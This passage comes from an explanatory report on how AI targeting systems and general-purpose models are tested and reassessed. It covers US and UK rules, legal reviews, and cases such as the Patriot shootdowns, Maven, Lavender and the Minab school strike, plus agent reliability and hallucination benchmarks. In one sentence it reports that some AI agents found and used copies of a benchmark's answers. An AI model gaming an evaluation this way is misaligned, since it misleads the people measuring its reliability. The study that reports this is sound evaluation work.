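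This separation is the best feature of the American procedure, because the people who want the system in service don't judge its final test. It depends on the director's office, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office's staff in May 2025, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

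### Who sets the pass mark?

Neither the directive nor the manual gives a minimum detection probability or a maximum false alarm rate. The directive requires testing that provides "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, but it doesn't specify a confidence level. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds of risk and reliability are set. Under the manual, developers retrain the model until it reaches the scores set in the programme's own requirements.

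As with civilian standards, one limit would not suit every system. The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. Without the mission condition, a weapon that never fired would meet this definition, because it would have no unintended engagements.

But the managers of a programme that is late and over budget have an interest in a low pass mark. Repeated attempts add to the problem by giving a bad system more chances to pass. If a supplier submits five retrained versions, each exactly as bad as the limit and each with a 5 per cent chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 23 per cent. An independent tester can guard against this by recording every attempt and demanding stronger evidence after a failure.

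### When must testers start again?

After the first round of operational testing, any change to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be tested to check that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. If a change gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a mode for searching without a radio link, testers may have to examine that state separately. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require new tests of the whole system.

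A weapon's surroundings can change even when its software doesn't, so the military service that owns it must watch for changes that call for more testing. For AI-enabled systems, the manual requires a monitoring plan, and the programme manager must define in advance what will trigger a new test. New sensors, new data feeds and a changing threat are reasons to measure performance again. Testers must also support ways to detect shifts in the incoming data early and to return to an earlier version if the new one behaves badly.

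An autonomous weapon that has passed the senior review also needs a new review by the three officials if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. "Substantially" has no numerical definition. A recogniser approved for desert would seem to need a new review before being used in a forest, while one retrained on 500 pictures of a new decoy might not.

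The directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy using new data, an unusual requirement in safety engineering. Quick reprogramming lets an army correct a dangerous mistake or respond to a new decoy.

### What happened to the directive in 2026?

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the update ordered by the June 2026 memorandum was due by early September. On 24 July, Just Security described the update as pending. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules, and it is too early to say whether the revision loosens or tightens them.

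The 2023 directive defines weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention and sets out how officials can approve them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) likewise explains that American policy does not prohibit such weapons. A revision that required a person to approve every target would therefore be a major change, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop.

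Congress has so far legislated mainly about what the Pentagon must tell it.

| Measure | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2024 | The secretary tells the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, with reasons | Law |
| Defence act for 2025 | A yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Law |
| Defence act for 2026 | Notice of each waiver, and a team to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models | Law |
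| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | The review process and testing criteria become law; systems keep records of how they select targets; a repository collects failures and near misses | Proposal |
| House committee's draft for 2027 | Guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions about the use of force | Proposal |

A notice about a waiver must reach Congress within 30 days and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law also adds legal reviews to the yearly report. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the assessment framework, says the framework will cover models already in use and guide the evaluation of future ones.

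The two drafts for 2027 would go further. The Senate committee's proposed record of near misses would give testers a count of errors in service, which they now lack, to compare with their predictions. The House proposal covers target development and recommendations to engage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It would therefore apply to the recogniser on an unarmed drone, which the directive leaves out.

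On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated compromise text. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was not yet law then. It has sections on the deputy directors of operational testing, the availability of annual reports, and an alternative test route for selected programmes.

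### The British approach

The British defence ministry's rulebook, JSP 936, applies to AI across the ministry, not only in weapons, so it covers target recognition on an unarmed drone in the same way as on a missile. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, and teams must plan testing, verification and validation for a system's whole life.

Neither the Pentagon nor the ministry publishes a detection rate that a recogniser must reach. The minimum in the ministry's guidance card is that the recogniser match the people or equipment it replaces. Testing this fairly requires showing analysts and the recogniser the same images, with launchers as rare as they are in the field.

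The British government's 2022 policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". The American rules are more specific about who approves an autonomous weapon and who holds the secret test data, but the British rules exclude fewer recognisers. A buyer could sensibly combine the British scope with the American rules on separate testers.

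### A vehicle's class is not its legal status

A recogniser's label describes what an object is, but whether soldiers may attack it depends largely on what it is being used for. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, limits attacks on objects to military objectives. These are objects that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

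| Correct label | Circumstances | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | Its crew is fighting | A military objective |
| Tank | Its crew has clearly surrendered | Attacking the crew is unlawful |
| Lorry | It is carrying shells to an enemy battery | Normally a military objective |
| Lorry | It is carrying grain to market | Normally a civilian object |
| Military truck | It serves only as a marked ambulance | Protected |

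A recogniser could label all five vehicles correctly and still give an operator no way to tell the lawful targets from the unlawful ones, because the two tanks may look identical from above.

Even when the target is a military objective, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The Department of Defense directive counts unacceptable collateral damage as an "unintended engagement". A strike on a correctly identified launcher beside a crowded house can therefore be a failure of the weapon system, even though a test of the recogniser would score the identification as correct.

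### What a legal review needs from testers

Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The treaty binds Britain. The United States never ratified it but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. If an autonomous weapon needs senior approval, the directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding.

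A lawyer can assess a rifle by examining its ammunition and accuracy. For a weapon that recognises targets, the lawyer also needs to know how it behaves around civilians, which ordinary tests often don't measure.

| What the lawyer needs to know | What a standard test reports | More useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How often it takes a civilian vehicle for a target | Mean average precision over all classes | The rate for civilian vehicles from the intended area, with an upper limit |
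| Where that rate holds | An average over the test set | Separate rates for each condition, and a list of untested ones |
| What happens elsewhere | A score for detecting unfamiliar images | Trials in which the weapon has to stop or ask the operator |
| What a wrong label leads to | The model's error rate | Exercises that include the operator and the safeguards |

Small percentages can also mislead a lawyer who doesn't know how many vehicles the weapon will examine. If a recogniser mislabels none of 299 civilian lorries in a test, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent. But if 20,000 different lorries pass through the area in a month, an error rate just below 1 per cent could still mean that up to 200 of them are labelled as launchers. To reduce that limit to two lorries, the recogniser would have to be tested on about 30,000 lorries without an error.

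No treaty specifies an acceptable error rate, so a lawyer can't compare a test result with a legal threshold. The lawyer can instead recommend restrictions, such as using the weapon only at sea or only where patrols have confirmed that no civilian traffic remains. To justify such a restriction, the lawyer needs reliable test results for those particular conditions.

Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Article 36 Reviews* (2017), written for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, recommends starting legal reviews as early as possible, giving military lawyers more technical training, and ensuring that engineers know what the law requires. A lawyer involved early could ask for civilian vehicles in the test set before the data-collection flights end. The American directive also requires legal review when the department modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, so each programme must decide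 whether a retrained recogniser counts as a modification.

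## What has the use of AI targeting in war shown?

War has exposed some fatal errors in automated targeting, but no armed force has published enough data to calculate a reliable error rate for a current AI system. The evidence also varies in quality. An official American review examined how Patriot missile units shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Most of what outsiders know about Israel's Lavender system comes from anonymous officers, whose accounts the Israeli military contradicts. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

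### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects incoming missiles and aircraft and fires missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, as the think tank CNAS (2017) recounts. Three crew members died. The Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, whereas a modern recogniser learns from data. But it had a similar task, because it classified each detected object and the classification could lead to a shot.

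The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. As a separate safeguard against such errors, friendly aircraft carry a device that answers a coded radio signal, but this identification system "performed very poorly". The same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

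The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. That makes sense under heavy missile attack, when people have no time to examine each object. But in Iraq, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. An army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had eroded the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft.

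The error rate depends heavily on what one counts. Of 11 engagements, nine were against missiles and two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage. Per coalition flight, the rate was only about one in 20,500. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was lower than this would take about 61,000 flights without a shootdown, more than the coalition made in the whole campaign.

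Exercises had already revealed the faulty safeguard, so the army didn't need such a test to discover the danger. The failure came after testing, when somebody should have repaired the fault or formally accepted the risk. The board recommended repairing the identification system, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control. It also noted that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes, so even an official review could not fully reconstruct what had happened.

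### Project Maven's accuracy

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir. The system combines images, radar and other intelligence to help staff choose targets. The most informative public figures on its accuracy are from Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), which described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system.

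| Who or what identified tanks | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Soldiers | 84% |
| Maven overall | about 60% |
| Maven in snow | below 30% |

These figures are now dated, and no newer ones broken down by weather or terrain appear to be public. The overall figure was at least twice the one for snow. The figures don't include the number of images, the types of tank or the false alarm rate. It is also unclear whether "correct" means the share of tanks that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right.

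On these figures, Maven would have failed the British minimum of matching the people it replaces, but it could still have been useful to soldiers. If it could examine images of 1,000 tanks in the time soldiers take to examine images of 100, it would find about 600 tanks while they would find 84. Whether that helps depends on how many lorries and barns it also reports as tanks, and on whether anyone has time to reject them.

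A targeting officer told Bloomberg that Maven made it possible to sign off 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which cut the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. These figures measure the officer's output, but a commander would also need to know how many wrong targets the officer approved at each speed.

### Lavender and the Israeli military's reply

In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation, *"Lavender"*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender used data about Gaza's residents to rate how likely each was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. The officers said the army approved its use after checking several hundred of its choices and finding about 90 per cent correct. One officer described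 spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

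If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. This estimate is quite uncertain. If the army had checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2,600 to 5,150 wrong names. The estimate also depends on who counted as a militant, because a looser definition would raise the measured accuracy without making anyone safer.

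A check that only confirms the target's sex would catch almost none of the errors if nearly all the wrongly marked people were men. The review the military describes could catch many more. Logs could help show which account is closer to the truth by recording how long analysts spent on each name, which other sources they opened and how many names they rejected. The military has not published such logs, so outsiders can't tell how often analysts followed the official procedure.

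### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It cites reporting by the Washington Post, not an official account of the model's role. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) instead says that more than 1,000 targets were struck in that time with Maven's help.

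The difference matters because a military may never attack a target that software proposes, and may attack others that have been on a list for years. Ranking targets with a language model is also a different task from finding tanks in images with a recogniser, so Maven's old accuracy figures can't be used to estimate the language model's errors.

A day has 86,400 seconds. If one person reviewed all 1,000 targets without a break, each would get about 86 seconds. More generally,

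time per target = 86,400 · R / (N · k),

where R is the number of reviewers on duty at any time, N the number of targets per day, and k the number of people who must review each target.

| Reviewers on duty | One review per target | Two reviews per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |

We therefore can't conclude that the reviews were too short without knowing how many people did them, and Central Command hasn't published that number. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reported that about 20 people using Maven in exercises could match a targeting cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That is only a clue, because the exercises don't show how Central Command organised its staff in 2026.

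The first day may also be a poor guide to review times, because planners can examine fixed sites weeks or years before a war. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in its first 38 days, or about 342 a day, which would give one reviewer 253 seconds per strike. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a figure of 5,000 targets in a day, from a book on Project Maven, which would leave one reviewer 17 seconds for each.

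Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses before Congress also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The experiments on automation bias make the concern reasonable, but they can't replace a record of how long reviewers actually took and how many wrong targets they caught.

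### What caused the Minab strike?

On the first day of the campaign, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, and some Iranian counts are higher. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that satellite images show the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016.

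A UN fact-finding mission published the most detailed official findings in September, based on interviews, images, munitions analysis and Iranian official statements. It concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact", as quoted in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible and that the attack was a war crime. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports the mission's view that US forces had failed to update their intelligence or confirm that the building was a military objective, and had acted recklessly.

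The American explanation has reached the public through leaks. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. Two people told reporters that Central Command had used target coordinates based on outdated data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. Just Security explains that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school a military target because the site had once belonged to the base.

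Three anonymous sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets. If this is true, a software safeguard worked and people overrode it, which is the opposite of automation bias.

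No one has proven whether AI contributed to the error. O'Connor summarises some media reports that blame excessive reliance on AI as well as old intelligence. But sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* say the military mainly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas planners would have selected the Minab base in advance. The New York Times reported that investigators were examining whether AI was at fault, and Central Command declined to tell The Washington Post (2026) whether AI had played a role.

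No published finding shows that an AI model mislabelled the school or added it to the target list. Claude or another part of Maven could have moved an existing entry up the list, summarised it without mentioning its age, or played no part. Investigators could tell which of these happened if they had a record of who or what created the entry, each change to its priority, and what reviewers saw before approving it.

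The strike also shows that more review time might not have been enough. An analyst could spend an hour on a target and still approve a school if every document on the screen listed it as a naval building. Reviewing targets years ahead gives analysts more time, but the sites may change before a strike. A testable requirement would block any strike until a named officer had checked an image no older than a fixed limit. Testers could then plant outdated entries in an exercise and count how many passed the check.

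### Can AI targeting reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of AI targeting argue that people make deadly mistakes without it, and that software can check more information than a tired analyst. The USS *Vincennes* case supports their argument, because 290 people on an airliner died after the crew rejected what was reportedly a correct identification. The passengers might have survived if the crew had used a machine they trusted more, or one that could delay a shot.

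Software could also check for specific dangers to civilians. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Lewis and Ilachinski of the American research organisation CNA suggested using AI to warn of civilians entering a target area, recognise protected symbols such as a red cross, and detect when operators may have confused one vehicle with another. By the time of the Minab strike, the school had its own wall, bright paint and playgrounds, so a similar program that compared old target records with new images might have detected the change.

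After the strike, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. It still can't correct outdated entries in the military's main databases. Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets on its own and that commanders decide on each strike.

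These changes are promising, but no one has published results from before and after them. If CNN's sources are right, people ignored warnings that the earlier system already produced, so adding more may achieve little unless somebody has to respond to them. Officers in a hurry will also learn to click past warnings if nearly every target on an old list triggers one, just as operators learn to ignore a recogniser with many false alarms.

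Larry Lewis, one of the two CNA researchers, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing procedures can make these errors faster. Lewis also said that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and that without an assessment after each operation they can't know whether their tools help. His argument is strong because he thinks AI could reduce harm.

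Even if AI reduces civilian deaths per strike, total civilian deaths can rise if it also increases the number of strikes. For example, if AI halves the average number of civilians killed per strike but lets a force carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half. The additional strikes might shorten the war, but defenders of AI targeting would need evidence for that as well. Nearly nine months after the campaign in Iran began, O'Connor described a continuing conflict without a decisive outcome.

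A military could test the claim that AI checks protect civilians without waiting for another war. It could mix several hundred former military sites that have become schools, clinics or homes with sites still in military use, then give the old records to two groups of analysts, only one of which would use the AI checks. It could then compare how many civilian sites each group approved as targets, how many real targets each rejected and how long each took. No such comparison appears to be public for Maven or Lavender.

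### What outsiders cannot judge

| Requirement | Patriot, 2003 | Lavender | Maven in Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: how often was it wrong? | 2 of 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft | Officers reported 90% correct; the military published no test | No error rate published |
| Safety: did review catch errors? | Operators were trained to trust the software | Officers described brief checks; the military described independent verification | Reviewer numbers, times and catch rates not published |
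| Accountability: can outsiders examine the decisions? | Public summary; full report classified | No decision logs published | No decision logs or final inquiry published |

Known mistakes can't supply the figures missing from the last column, because many damaged sites are never investigated. If Minab were the only wrong target among 13,000 strikes, the error rate would be less than one in 10,000, but that assumes investigators found every error. The UN mission also attributed a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd to the United States, while Central Command denied launching any strikes into the city that day. Neither incident can be counted as an AI error without evidence of what the software did.

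Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy could exploit known weaknesses. The Pentagon could withhold such details and still publish how many reviewers there were, the distribution of their review times, the share of proposals they rejected, and how many stale-data warnings they overrode. Inspectors with security clearance could check the more sensitive accuracy figures and logs.

A lack of information doesn't seem to explain the Pentagon's silence about Minab. The military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school site, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). According to Egypt Independent, investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official attributed the delay to a need to examine failures that went back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from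 probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November.

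## How are general-purpose and frequently updated models assessed?

Evaluators of general-purpose models test many tasks, run each task several times, and test again when the model changes. A target recogniser does one job in an approved set of conditions, and its parameters stay fixed, so testers evaluate the version that soldiers will use. A language model may summarise reports and rank targets on the same day, and its supplier may replace it within weeks.

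### What fails when the tasks are open-ended

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* why the usual engineering definition of reliability doesn't yet work for agents, which are models that act through tools such as web browsers and databases. Testers need a clear definition of failure, but an agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule. Testers also need an operational profile, but nobody can list every web page, tool and instruction an agent will encounter. And the operating conditions don't stay fixed, because the surrounding software, data and users keep changing.

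The failure-free formula therefore supports a much narrower claim than it does for a recogniser. If a model summarises 2,995 reports without an error, testers can claim an error rate below 0.1 per cent for similar reports, but they can't claim anything about the fuel calculations that staff may ask it to do the next day.

Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. An agent that completes a task in 90 per cent of attempts will complete it five times in a row only 59 per cent of the time, if the attempts are independent.

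Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, propose matching the test to the type of system. Testers score a language model's answers, an agent's whole sequence of actions, and the agreement between images and text in a model that handles both. They report eight dimensions separately and apply vetoes, so that a good average can't hide a critical failure. For example, an unsafe-action rate of 20 per cent or more puts the system in the lowest safety band. The veto is sensible, but the limit is lax because an agent with a rate of 19 per cent would avoid it. Raza and colleagues have not yet validated the framework in use, and they exclude robots and real-time control.

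### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked for properties that safety engineers value in several industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They turned these into 12 metrics, each running from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
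| | Mix of actions | How similar the proportions of each type of action are between attempts |
| | Order of actions | How few edits turn one attempt's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and tool use vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change, divided by ordinary accuracy |
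| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a successful task has higher confidence than a failed one |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
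| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it does break one |

Outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) · Σ (2pₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ the share of attempts at task t that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because users can learn to avoid a task that an agent always fails.

According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of this formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, and outside readers spotted the mistake. The corrected formula still inflates scores when there are few attempts. An agent that succeeds at random half the time gets an average score of 0.2 over five attempts, because chance makes some sets of five lopsided.

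For resources, the score is e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of the standard deviation to the mean across an agent's costs, times and tool calls. An average ratio of 0.5 gives a score of 0.61.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They calculate it separately as

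safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) · (1 − harm).

Even this score can look reassuring, and a buyer learns more from how often an agent breaks a rule. The agent ranked second on the tracker scored 0.97 for safety despite breaking a rule in 6 per cent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53 out of 1.

### How far did reliability follow capability?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but another team had found errors in 24 of them.

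The models attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. Another language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

| Agent on the tracker | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
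| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. However, the more accurate agents were nearly always more reliable, with a correlation of about 0.92 between the two scores across the tracker's 15 agents. How small the improvement looks also depends on the scale. The most accurate agent's error rate is a quarter of the least accurate agent's, while its reliability score is half as far from perfect.

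About four-fifths of that gain in reliability came from predictability, mainly because the weakest agents were badly overconfident. Consistency hardly rose, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each attempt but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, but rewording an instruction could still reduce their accuracy, especially on the open-ended GAIA tasks. On those tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors.

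Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs a separate test because accuracy guarantees it only when accuracy is perfect. Of two agents that each complete 80 per cent of tasks, one may always fail the same fifth, while the other fails a different fifth each time. A manager can give a person the tasks that the first agent always fails, but can't know in advance which tasks the second will fail.

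The study has limits that matter to a defence buyer. It covers no deliberate attacks, uses only one software setup per benchmark, and includes no tasks that resemble military work. The researchers also turned off random word sampling where possible, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

The study also showed that an agent can look for the answers to a test, a problem that testers of recognisers don't have. Some agents found copies of the GAIA answers online, and the answers were also in a folder that the agents could open. The researchers blocked both routes before the final tests.

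### Guessing when the model doesn't know

A recogniser can withhold a label, and a language model can similarly admit that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The guessing rate, which the company calls the hallucination rate, is

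wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Correct answers don't count, so the rate describes only what a model does when it fails to answer correctly.

| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

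The first figure comes from the company's November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, the second and third from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the last two from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Judging by the two rates for Carbon, changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model, so testers need to record the setting.

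A model with a low guessing rate isn't necessarily accurate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent, and the highest net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 67. It therefore answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, so it guessed on more than half of those it couldn't answer correctly.

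Which kind of model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A hypothetical model that answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and 2 per cent wrongly, and declines the rest, would give 19 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable, but also 10 fewer wrong ones. Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than 1.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for background research, but it is unlikely to be true for the coordinates of a target.

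Models seem to be improving. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that in November 2025 all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a guessing rate of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5. At an accuracy of 57 per cent, this means GPT-5.5 answered about 37 per cent of all questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the Gemini model's progress to fewer wrong answers. But in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the older rates are not directly comparable with the new ones.

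### Which updates need a new assessment?

Google released four models in seven weeks this autumn, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If every change required a full assessment, systems built on such models would never be deployed.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

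| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on recent patients, within limits set out in the original assessment | No |
| Unplanned retraining that makes the system less accurate for older patients, enough to affect compliance | Yes |
| Using the same model to decide who can go home | Yes, because the purpose is new |
| A different font on the screen | No |

A hospital that substantially modifies a system takes on the provider's legal duties. The rule is harder to apply when a company builds its product on another firm's language model, because the company can't foresee how the next version will behave. It can keep using the old version for as long as the supplier offers it, or specify in advance the tests that any replacement must pass.

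Medical regulators already approve some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. According to its December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Ferrario and Hatherley note that the agency's earlier framework also paired such plans with monitoring in real use.

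For example, a company whose software finds lung tumours could plan to retrain it for new brands of scanner. The plan might require 1,000 scans from each brand and an untouched test set, and allow release only if the new version finds at least 92 per cent of tumours overall and 88 per cent in every age group. Such a plan works well when a product has one purpose and its manufacturer controls the retraining. It is less suited to replacing a whole language model, which may affect thousands of tasks that the plan doesn't mention.

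### Is a changed model still the same system?

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) argues that reassessment rules rest on a judgement about identity, because an approval covers an updated system only if it is still the system that the assessors approved. In one example, a disease outbreak changes a hospital's mix of patients. The provider retrains its triage system every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes. Average accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that nothing essential has changed, but many doctors consider it a different system.

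Ferrario answers this by adapting a philosophical theory of artefacts. A system stays the same over time if it keeps the same function, has the same requirements for working properly, and meets them to the same degree. The triage system keeps its function, but the fairness constraints and explanations change its list of requirements. Unless the provider planned for these changes, the result is a new system that the old certificate doesn't cover.

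The argument is useful because it draws attention to what the evidence was about, which stable accuracy alone can't establish. But the third condition, taken literally, is too strict, since even an improvement would create a new system. The Act's test is more practical because it is based on whether a change affects compliance. Ferrario also wants to summarise how well a system meets its requirements in one number, which, like any other weighted score, could hide a serious failure.

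The question also arises for copies in use at the same time. In the example, the provider has sold licences to twelve institutions. If each institution's engineers have changed its copy, a test or a repair after an accident in one hospital may no longer apply to the other eleven. Ferrario argues that the Act gives no clear criterion for such cases and recommends that providers describe the intended purpose precisely enough to be checked.

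### Regression tests and monitoring

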